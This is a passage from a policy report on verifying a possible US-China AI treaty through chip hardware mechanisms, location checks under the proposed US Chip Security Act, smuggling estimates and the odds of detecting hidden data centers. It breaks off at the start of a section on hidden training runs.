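Chip designers built current security features for cloud computing, where the main worry is a dishonest employee or another customer. The design described in *AMD SEV-SNP* treats the hosting company's software as hostile but assumes the company will not physically attack the chip. *PAL*M* (2026), a system that uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to attest to properties of AI models, also leaves out physical attacks such as swapping one GPU for another. That is reasonable for a cloud company, which would lose its customers by attacking their data, but not under a treaty, where the host is the party suspected of cheating.

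The most valuable target is the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracts it can sign false reports without using the chip. To protect the key, an enclosure would have to detect drilling, probing and lasers while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat, the output of one Nvidia B200. A seal between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure around both would need openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

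How much this weakness matters depends on how much work it takes to open each chip. If a specialist needed a week to open one without leaving a trace, opening 10,000 would take about 200 specialist-years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues on similar grounds that a treaty needs tamper-evident hardware, which shows inspectors that someone has interfered, rather than unbreakable hardware. Petrie and Aarne agree when the aim is only to verify past work. A promise about future work requires a chip that disables itself before an attacker gets in, for example by burning out its own circuits with a surge of voltage.

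Even with tamper-evident chip enclosures, inspectors would need to visit data centers and examine a random sample.

### Design, production and replacement

Changing a chip takes years because a new design has to be engineered, tested and manufactured, and buyers then have to replace the chips they own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that engineering and manufacturing take one to four years for all leading designs. Using data from Epoch AI, they estimate that a new generation takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one at the frontier. A 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and others, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, has similar steps.

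| Step | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing chips | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Design and test of one FlexHEG version that fits existing chips | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| FlexHEG deployed through firmware or added parts, if integration proves easy | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| New chips with built-in FlexHEG displace older ones | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
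| On-chip metering developed, then widespread | 5.5–8 years | Aarne and others, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

If manufacturers started active work in January 2027, the fourth row would give a date between autumn 2030 and late 2034. That estimate does not appear to include time for a redesign after a successful attack or for a rival government to accept the result.

These estimates are weak. Petrie and Aarne call their estimate of one to four years rough, and they note that Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, though some sources estimate that a major change takes three years. Aarne also helped produce both of the longer figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The reports set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI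 Compute* still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development.

The engineering work is modest by comparison. Petrie and Aarne outline four projects that total roughly 50 to 90 person-years before integration, and they expect a major effort to cost between $10 million and $100 million. Most of the delay in the built-in version comes from the production cycle and the stock of chips already installed, so a larger research team could do little to shorten it.

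### Trusting a chip the other side made

A Chinese inspector would have no reason to believe a signed report from a processor designed in California, and an American inspector would be equally suspicious of a processor from Shenzhen. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite a precedent for this distrust, the speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A flaw in a physical enclosure could be harder to spot than one in a published algorithm.

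The two governments could review an existing design line by line, but commercial security features are often tied to a manufacturer's secret technology. They could instead create a new design together, with each side justifying every choice. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. They could also nest two enclosures, one from each side. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost of a chip. Each side could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips, but Aarne and Petrie advise against doing the same with the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw might let its maker restrict the rival's computing.

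Both governments would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident observers from each bloc, and detailed testing of about one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, that sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but with 100 altered devices the chance falls to about 10%. Randomly allocating devices to buyers would make a small altered batch less useful, since the saboteur could not choose who received it.

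They think a basic version of this system could expand relatively quickly and that very high assurance would come with enough time, but neither judgment includes a date that negotiators could use.

### How fast new chips would take over

Once every new chip has the mechanism, the share of AI computing power that has it depends on how quickly the total stock of AI chips grows. If the stock multiplies by g each year, the original chips make up g⁻ᵗ of it after t years, so the share with the mechanism is about 1 − g⁻ᵗ. This ignores retirement, which would raise the share slightly. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out.

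The best recent figure for g is about 3, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025. The average growth factor since 2022 is about 3.3. A newer Epoch AI figure of 2.5 is for growth in quarterly additions since 2024 rather than in the total stock, but the stock's growth would move toward 2.5 if additions kept rising at that rate.

| Yearly growth, g | Basis | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
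|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Stock, average since 2022 | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 3 | Stock, 2025 | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| 2.5 | New additions since 2024 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 1.5 | Assumed slowdown | 33% | 56% | 70% |

The last row matters because a treaty that limited AI development might also reduce demand for chips. Coverage would then rise more slowly, and the parties would depend on older chips for longer.

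The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. Nvidia's chips account for just over 60% of the world's AI computing power. If Nvidia alone added the mechanism and kept a 60% share of new chips, coverage after three years would be about 58% with g at 3, and it could never pass 60%. A country that export controls cut off from the newest chips might also take much longer than the world as a whole to reach the same coverage.

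Even when a high percentage of chips carry the mechanism, the rest can have a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If every chip made after that date had carried the mechanism, those 15 million would make up only about 4% of the stock in three years, but most of them would still work. One percent of them, 150,000 H100-equivalents at their rated speed, could perform 10²⁷ operations in 77 days. At the 2025 growth rate, each year's delay in shipping the first protected chips triples the amount of computing power without the mechanism.

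### The older chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that favors hardware governance, accepts that much of the world's computing power would stay outside such a system during a long transition. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records. Owners would then return some of the chips for retrofitting, and inspectors would oversee the rest. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips, but they concede that a government could press companies to falsify their records.

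Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part to retrofit is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Operators can already replace these cards, and Amazon puts its own into Nvidia racks. A guarantee processor on the card would have access to the traffic between servers and could read the GPU's memory, but it would not be on the faster links that connect GPUs directly. The big cloud companies have built their networks around their own cards and would find them costly to replace.

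A simpler option is to plug a monitoring device into a spare slot in the server. But the data would reach it through several other components, so a sophisticated owner might feed it false readings. In the version that Petrie and Aarne examined, Nvidia's Confidential Computing also blocked outside devices from reading the GPU's memory, so Nvidia would have to change that security feature to give the monitor access.

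A firmware update would avoid the hardware work. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small control processors, some with full access to its memory. Nvidia could reprogram them to act as monitors, but nobody else could, because the chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A rival government would have to trust proprietary code on a proprietary chip.

Retrofitting half the older chips would raise first-year coverage from 67% to 83% if g is 3. Technicians would need access to each server, and inspectors would have to confirm afterward that owners had not detached the new parts, which are easier to remove than functions inside the chip. The remaining older chips would have to remain under cameras and seals, or stay switched off, as MIRI's draft agreement would require wherever inspectors could not verify their use.

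## Chip location checks and the US Chip Security Act

Most functions that would let a chip report on its own use are still years away, but location checks can run on chips that data centers already have. The United States wants them to catch smugglers, who have moved restricted AI chips into China, rather than to verify a treaty. Since May 2025, Congress has been considering whether to require them, which provides a dated record of how long a government takes to require a tool that engineers could already build.

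### Timing a signal

To check a chip's location, a landmark server, whose own location is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond the exchange takes. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

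That is an upper limit, and usually a loose one. Cables rarely run straight, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to produce a signature, so a chip 300 km away could also take 10 milliseconds to answer. Deliberately delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away, and no signal can travel faster than light, so an owner cannot make a distant chip appear nearby. Microwave links through air carry signals at close to 300,000 km a second, so a cautious inspector would use that speed, which raises the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km.

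Suppose an American company sells chips to a data center in Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber or 17 by microwave. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Using several servers narrows down the location, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes a version with a dozen or more servers and notes that businesses have used such methods for years.

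In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of export checks with Avellar, explains that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 and that it uses the attestation already built into modern GPUs, so nobody would have to redesign the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in 2024, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It described the method as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls.

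A timely reply does not show what the chip is computing or whether a customer in China is renting it over the internet. The check also works only when the chip is on and connected, so Avellar and Grunewald point out that it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They would use it as a first filter, followed by an inspection or a video walkthrough when something looks wrong. Some alarms would be false, because operators also remove chips that have failed.

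### Why the key has to stay secret

The server can work out from the timing how far away the sender of the reply is, but only the signature shows that the sender is the chip. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen and leaves a computer behind to forward the server's messages. Each random number still has to travel to Shenzhen to be signed and back again, and the delay shows that the chip has moved. But if the smuggler has copied the chip's secret key, the computer in Malaysia can sign the number itself and answer within a few milliseconds. The server would then record a compliant chip in Malaysia while the real one trained a model in China.

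Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract these keys. They propose identifying each GPU by measurable features of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. The tests were small, though, and re-identifying a chip is easier than detecting an expert's attempt to imitate one.

A smuggler would also have to repeat the work for every chip, which might deter a trafficker with a few thousand chips and no laboratory but might not deter a government with a chip laboratory.

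### What the bill requires

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The problem behind the bill, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, is that BIS, the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale.

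Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version on May 8, 2025, according to congress.wiki's *Chip Security Act*. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later with seven co-sponsors, including Illinois Democrat Bill Foster. The eight House sponsors were evenly split between the parties.

The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. It also ordered a study of further mechanisms, including checks on the work that chips do and ways to alter illegally obtained chips. Sponsors loosened the bill over the following year. The House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed substitute dated July 15, listed several ways to comply, and by late August an amendment from Huizenga (2025) allowed a year instead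 of 180 days.

The most detailed later version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June 2026 for the annual defense bill. Commerce could accept any of these as proof that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic attestations, which here means statements by a company that controls the chips, usually an American one, that all of them are accounted for;
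- pings, the timed signals between a chip and a landmark server;
- another mechanism, or a combination, that Commerce finds convincing.

Commerce would choose among them and could set different rules for different regions and buyers. The table compares the deadlines with those in the original bill. The last column applies if the June text becomes law at the end of December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 text | June 2026 text | Latest date |
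|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | None at this stage | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | None | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| First mechanisms required | 180 days | 1 year | End of December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years, then yearly for three more | End of December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms required | Commerce must act within 2 years of the study, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may act within 2 years of the study | End of December 2030 |

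In the forum post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects to these deadlines and to the word "periodic". She wants inspections to be random or at short notice, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring chips back or hide them. She stresses that the deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

Her quotations from the March 2026 committee version also show that the wording had softened again by June. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, while the June version says the rule "may include" one. The June version also no longer lists workload checks as a subject of the study, although Commerce could still examine them under a general heading.

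Other clauses limit what Commerce could demand. The bill does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. Chips inside the United States are exempt. Commerce could waive any requirement if it consulted three other departments, found that the checks put an undue burden on American competitiveness, met other conditions, and told Congress 30 days beforehand.

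### Whether the checks were feasible

When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said the technology for it already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 that month, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

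Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. He told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster co-sponsored the bill and wants it to pass, so his account is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia later required location software from some of its customers, which supports his account better.

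Both sides could still have been partly right, because they were answering different questions. Engineers had shown that a chip could respond to a timed signal, which was all the sponsors needed to claim. The association's word "untested" was fair if it meant that the checks had not been tested against well-equipped smugglers on chips in many countries. Its phrase "potentially infeasible" was much harder to defend, especially because the bill accepted site inspections and company statements as alternatives.

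Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options in a September report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner (2026) describes the report as examining what location checks can and cannot do for export enforcement. The Spanish-language news site Infobae, relying on MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET found pings to be the cheapest option and that the magazine considered them the hardest to evade. Pings were also the option that the industry had most reason to call untested.

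The cost difference comes from staffing. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), assumes an average of $240,000 a year for each BIS employee. At that rate, the $1 million that the 2024 paper allowed for several years of pings would pay for about four employees for one year. CBO expects the whole Act to need only ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031, but those ten would write regulations, process licenses and look for unlicensed exporters. They could not also inspect data centers around the world, so Commerce would have to rely on pings, company statements or inspectors employed by someone else.

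Opponents also raised security objections that would apply even if location checks were feasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that attackers could exploit the added functions, and Nvidia objected to backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out requiring a kill switch. That settles the question of kill switches, but it does not show that software reporting to outside servers adds no risk. The June text asks Commerce to assess that risk in its later study. Mark Dalton complains in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that attaching the bill to defense legislation has left little room to debate such points.

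### Nvidia's own tracking

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their GPUs across data centers. Each data center GPU carries a factory certificate, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, which summarizes a report in The Register. The software collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs them with that certificate, and sends them to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

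At first, using it was optional for customers. In early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that refused. On November 30 Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in AI, outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Commerce will be able to use the results in its audits and that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia said more than 100,000 GPUs were already covered.

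That is a small part of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted by January 2026, even if each covered GPU is several times as fast as an H100. Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone, more than four times the number of covered GPUs.

The requirement also affects only customers who deal openly with Nvidia. A smuggler will not install the software, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has announced no enforcement procedure or penalty for those who refuse. The requirement is therefore mainly useful against buyers who enroll their chips and later resell them, because Nvidia has a reason to visit when the chips stop reporting.

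### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The Act gained support in November from a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore under investigation for alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scandal strengthened a bipartisan push to add several chip bills to the defense authorization bill, and that House leaders of both parties favored including chip restrictions. The Senate's version already contained the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

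Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on December 4 that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to include the Act and two other chip measures in the final defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Unnamed people told Eastland that the bills had changed little and that the package could appear within days. She writes that the Act would make Commerce require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that inspections and company records are still alternatives to pings.

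The Act was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defense bill containing it and the president had to sign it. The odds were good, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century and the Act had already survived the House-Senate talks, when the White House usually lobbies for final changes. A year earlier, a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, had dropped out of the defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

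The Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require owners to have a license to operate an advanced GPU, and each chip to verify its license before connecting. That would bring the chip licensing mechanisms that researchers have proposed into US law. It would also revive the industry's complaint about kill switches, which the current text was written to avoid.

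### Thirty-one months for an existing tool

If the Act becomes law in December 2026 and Commerce uses its full year, the first requirement will apply 31 months after Cotton introduced the bill. Nearly all of that time will have gone to redrafting, lobbying, waiting for a place in the defense bill, and writing the rule. Engineering accounts for little of it, since the chips already had keys and could sign messages, and seven months after the bill appeared Nvidia announced software that could identify which country a chip was in.

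Rehman assumes that industry pressure extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. That may be right, but the longer deadline was already in Huizenga's August 2025 amendment, seven months before the semiconductor association published its objection. The industry could have lobbied privately before publishing it, or the sponsors may have doubted that Commerce could write a rule in six months.

Nvidia moved faster once it wanted to. It extended its requirement from some Southeast Asian partners to overseas neoclouds in about a month, because it controls who gets its chips and needed no statute. So 31 months is a reasonable figure for ordinary legislation about a contested tool, but a poor guide to how fast a government could act in an emergency. A treaty would need similar domestic laws. Some of that legislative work could overlap with the engineering, but a forecast that covers only the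 engineering omits the time needed to pass those laws.

The order of events also differs from a roadmap with a verification gate. The United States began restricting the most advanced chips in 2022, about five years before the first compulsory location check would arrive at the end of 2027, and smugglers have taken advantage of the gap. Washington accepted that leakage because it judged a leaky control better than none. Congress also did not wait for a check that had withstood adversarial testing. The June text calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect, with stronger ones to follow. A government can impose limits before verification is ready when it is restricting its own exporters, but in a treaty it would have to persuade a rival to accept that order.

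### A check that only one side accepts

A buyer in Malaysia accepts location software because it can't get the chips otherwise. A treaty partner would not have that reason, and the check would have to change in several ways before it could serve both governments.

Location checks for a treaty would have to be much more precise than those for export controls. An export official only needs to know that a chip is not in China, and knowing its location to within 1,000 km can be enough for that. Treaty inspectors would need to know that the chip was inside the declared data center and not in an unlisted building 20 km away. Those 20 km add only 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip through fiber, which could easily be less than the variation in how long a chip takes to sign its reply. Inspectors would probably have to put a trusted server inside each declared site and protect it from the site's owner.

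Location checks would also have to cover both countries' chips. The Act exempts chips in the United States, so it would provide China with no information about American data centers, and it provides Washington with none about Chinese-made chips. Beijing has repeatedly denounced this bill and its two companions as an attempt to weaponize trade and technology. Chinese officials might well see a later proposal for mutual location checks as the same policy under another name.

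Trusting the keys is also a problem, as it is with any function built into a chip. The Commerce Department can rely on Nvidia, an American company under American law, to install the keys and run the servers. A Chinese inspector would have to consider that Nvidia might have kept copies, which would let it answer location checks on behalf of chips that were somewhere else.

Location pings for export control run on existing chips, but mutual checks on declared sites would probably need some of the new infrastructure that Harack and colleagues expect to require major investment.

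A future treaty could still reuse some of the data. The Act would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every covered chip exported from the United States. Rehman argues that this record would be very useful for treaty verification and that Congress should make it compulsory. It would help most in third countries, where neither rival controls the data centers and both would want to know who holds the chips. But Commerce could choose not to keep the record, and even a complete one would omit chips that never left the United States, so the two governments would need another source for those chips.

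## How much computing power could go undetected

Without a complete record of where AI chips are, governments can still estimate how many are missing. They add up the chips a country should have and subtract the ones that inspectors have located:

hidden stock = chips made at home + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − scrapped chips − located chips

Undetected computing power is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose a country made 300,000 chips, legally imported 800,000 and scrapped 20,000, and inspectors have located 1,050,000. That leaves 30,000 missing. But if the production and import records could be wrong by 3%, the error is 33,000 chips. The country could be hiding 60,000 chips or none, and the inspectors would have no grounds for an accusation.

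### Errors in each term

Production records are the best of the inputs because so few factories make advanced chips, but they show who bought a chip more reliably than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which includes only sites visible enough to confirm from public sources, accounts for 15% of the chips. Of the 4.5 million without a traced owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for worldwide.

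Domestic chip production adds a different source of error. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, so the uncertainty is about how many chips known factories make. An outsider may know roughly how many wafers a Chinese plant processes but not how many working chips each wafer yields.

Epoch AI converts smuggled chips into H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and another measure of speed could give a different total.

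Exports that smugglers divert are the largest source of error for China, and several groups have tried to measure them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of China's, which implies that China's stock is about 2 million H100-equivalents.

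Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. One is the alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme. Its alleged organizer, company cofounder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The other is Megaspeed, a small-scale example of the subtraction method. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows that none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China.

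Epoch AI then scales up its estimate to include undiscovered smuggling. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged chips really reached China. If investigators find 25% of all smuggled chips, the true total is 520,000. If they find 10%, it is 1.3 million, and if they find 80%, it is about 160,000. Epoch AI's median detection rate is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, although a footnote puts the top at 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

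The second approach uses sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Both approaches estimate the same flow of smuggled chips, so the two figures should agree, and their ranges overlap widely.

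Other estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a US think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work through 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These two estimates and Epoch AI's are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to estimate dealers' sales.

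Trade records alone reveal very little diversion. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about 1.2 million chips from legal imports and domestic production. If smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million more, the total is between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Better sales records would hardly narrow that range, because a 10% error in the legal and domestic count is 120,000 chips, and the smuggling range is more than ten times as wide.

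The number of chips in the United States is harder to estimate, because these counts sort chips by owner, and an American company may keep its chips in Malaysia. Subtracting China's 1.12 million from the world total leaves about 19 million, so the American figure must be lower than that, but it is still several times China's. If the United States has 10 million chips, 1% of its stock is 100,000, which equals about 9% of China's. A treaty that tolerated the same hidden percentage on both sides would let the United States hide far more chips.

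### Smuggled chips and hidden chips

China might show treaty inspectors chips that Washington has lost track of. C4ADS found Chinese universities buying restricted Nvidia chips through contracts that appear in Chinese government records. A government that signed a treaty could declare such chips, and most of the 660,000 might then be accounted for. Smuggling estimates are therefore better evidence of how badly outsiders can lose count than of how many chips a state could keep secret once inspectors arrived. They also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US rules generally permit. A treaty would have to assign those chips to either the country where they are located or the country that uses them.

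In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *Plan A*, a scenario for a US-China agreement. A reader's comment on *Plan A* quotes the group's supplement on covert projects, which assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. Under those assumptions, the supplement estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock of more than 100 million, several times today's.

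*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who helped write the scenario, puts the corresponding figure at 98.5% of existing chips traced. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox repeats the group's claim that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare.

These numbers are much higher than what anyone has achieved. Epoch AI, working from public records, has found owners for 78% of chips. Closing the gap would require customers' records, compulsory declarations and inspectors with a right of entry, a combination no government has yet tried. The estimate also depends on American competence, and Kokotajlo's team say their members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. It is reasonable to treat 1.5% as what a well-run regime might achieve and to plan for something worse.

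### The claim of a 15% error

In his post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer writes that intelligence agencies have historically accounted for covert assets such as tanks and warheads to within a median error of 15%. He gives no source for this figure, and its origin has not been traced, so it is unclear which countries, weapons and years it covers.

Some well-known estimates were much further off. In 1957 an official American report claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. According to *Are you really in a race?*, a secret US estimate recorded that observers had seen only four by June 1961. In Cuba, the error was an underestimate. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* recounts that the United States found the Soviet missiles there in 1962 only because the agency's director ignored his analysts' advice and pressed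 for spy flights. Both cases are compatible with a median error of 15%, because half of all estimates have larger errors, with no limit on how large. But a government deciding whether to sign a treaty cares most about the largest errors.

Even if the figure is right, it would not be reassuring, because 15 percent of 2 million chips is 300,000, enough for a very large training run.

The 15% figure is also hard to apply to chips. Clymer expects that chips should be easier to count than tanks because a few companies make them and keep sales records. But they are also harder to count because their number grows much faster than any army's tank fleet. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, so a count that was exact in January was badly wrong by December. Clymer thinks it would be hard to know whether China had diverted 5% of its computing power. That 5% is a judgment rather than a measurement,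 but it is a more useful planning figure than the 15%.

### Combining independent signals

Inspectors can infer from an accounting gap that chips may be missing, but they need evidence from the sites themselves to know where to look. One site can provide several kinds of evidence.

- Construction and cooling: satellites can see large chillers and cooling towers. A classifier that Clymer built recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it.
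- Power: a data center draws a steady load day and night. So do smelters and cryptocurrency mines.
- Trade and finance: bank records can show purchases that match no declared site, and Wasil and colleagues would look for chip imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need.
- People: builders, technicians, researchers and neighbors may talk, and spies may recruit them.

A site escapes detection only if every signal misses it. Suppose that satellites have a 50% chance of exposing a certain large site within a year, power records 30%, trade and financial records 20%, and informants 40%. If these signals are independent, the chance that all four miss the site is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 17%, so the chance of detection is about 83%.

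In practice, however, the signals overlap. If power records expose only sites that satellites would have found anyway, they add nothing, and the combined chance of detection falls to 76%. Satellites and power records also both become less effective as sites get smaller. At a small site the four chances might be 5%, 5%, 20% and 15%, which combine to 39%. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is hard to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites remain reliable down to about 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding the site. They cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

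The chance that an informant exposes a secret project depends more on how many people know about it than on the size of the building. If each person has a 0.5% chance per year of giving the secret away, a project with 200 people has a 63% chance of exposure in a year, and one with 50 people has a 22% chance.

Screening for smaller sites produces more false alarms because there are more sites to screen. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 survey that estimated there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A screening method that wrongly flags 5% of sites would flag about 50 of 1,000 large data centers, but 1,000 of 20,000 smaller ones. Inspectors could check far fewer than 1,000 sites with the 20 challenge visits a year that MIRI's draft allows in each country.

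Few published sources estimate the overall chance of catching a covert project, and those that do give no estimate of how long it would take. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader who spread training across many sites would be "highly unlikely" to keep the operation secret, but it gives no probability. The AI Futures range covers how much computing power a state could hide but not how soon others would find it.

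If the signals together have a 10% chance of exposing a site each month, they have a 72% chance of doing so within a year, but only about 12% during a 35-day training run. Inspectors have longer than the training run to find a hidden site, because the owner must build it first. If building and equipping it takes a year, the chance of exposure before the run ends is about 75%.

### How long a hidden training run would take

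Suppose that a government has 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents and that a training run uses a third of their rated speed.

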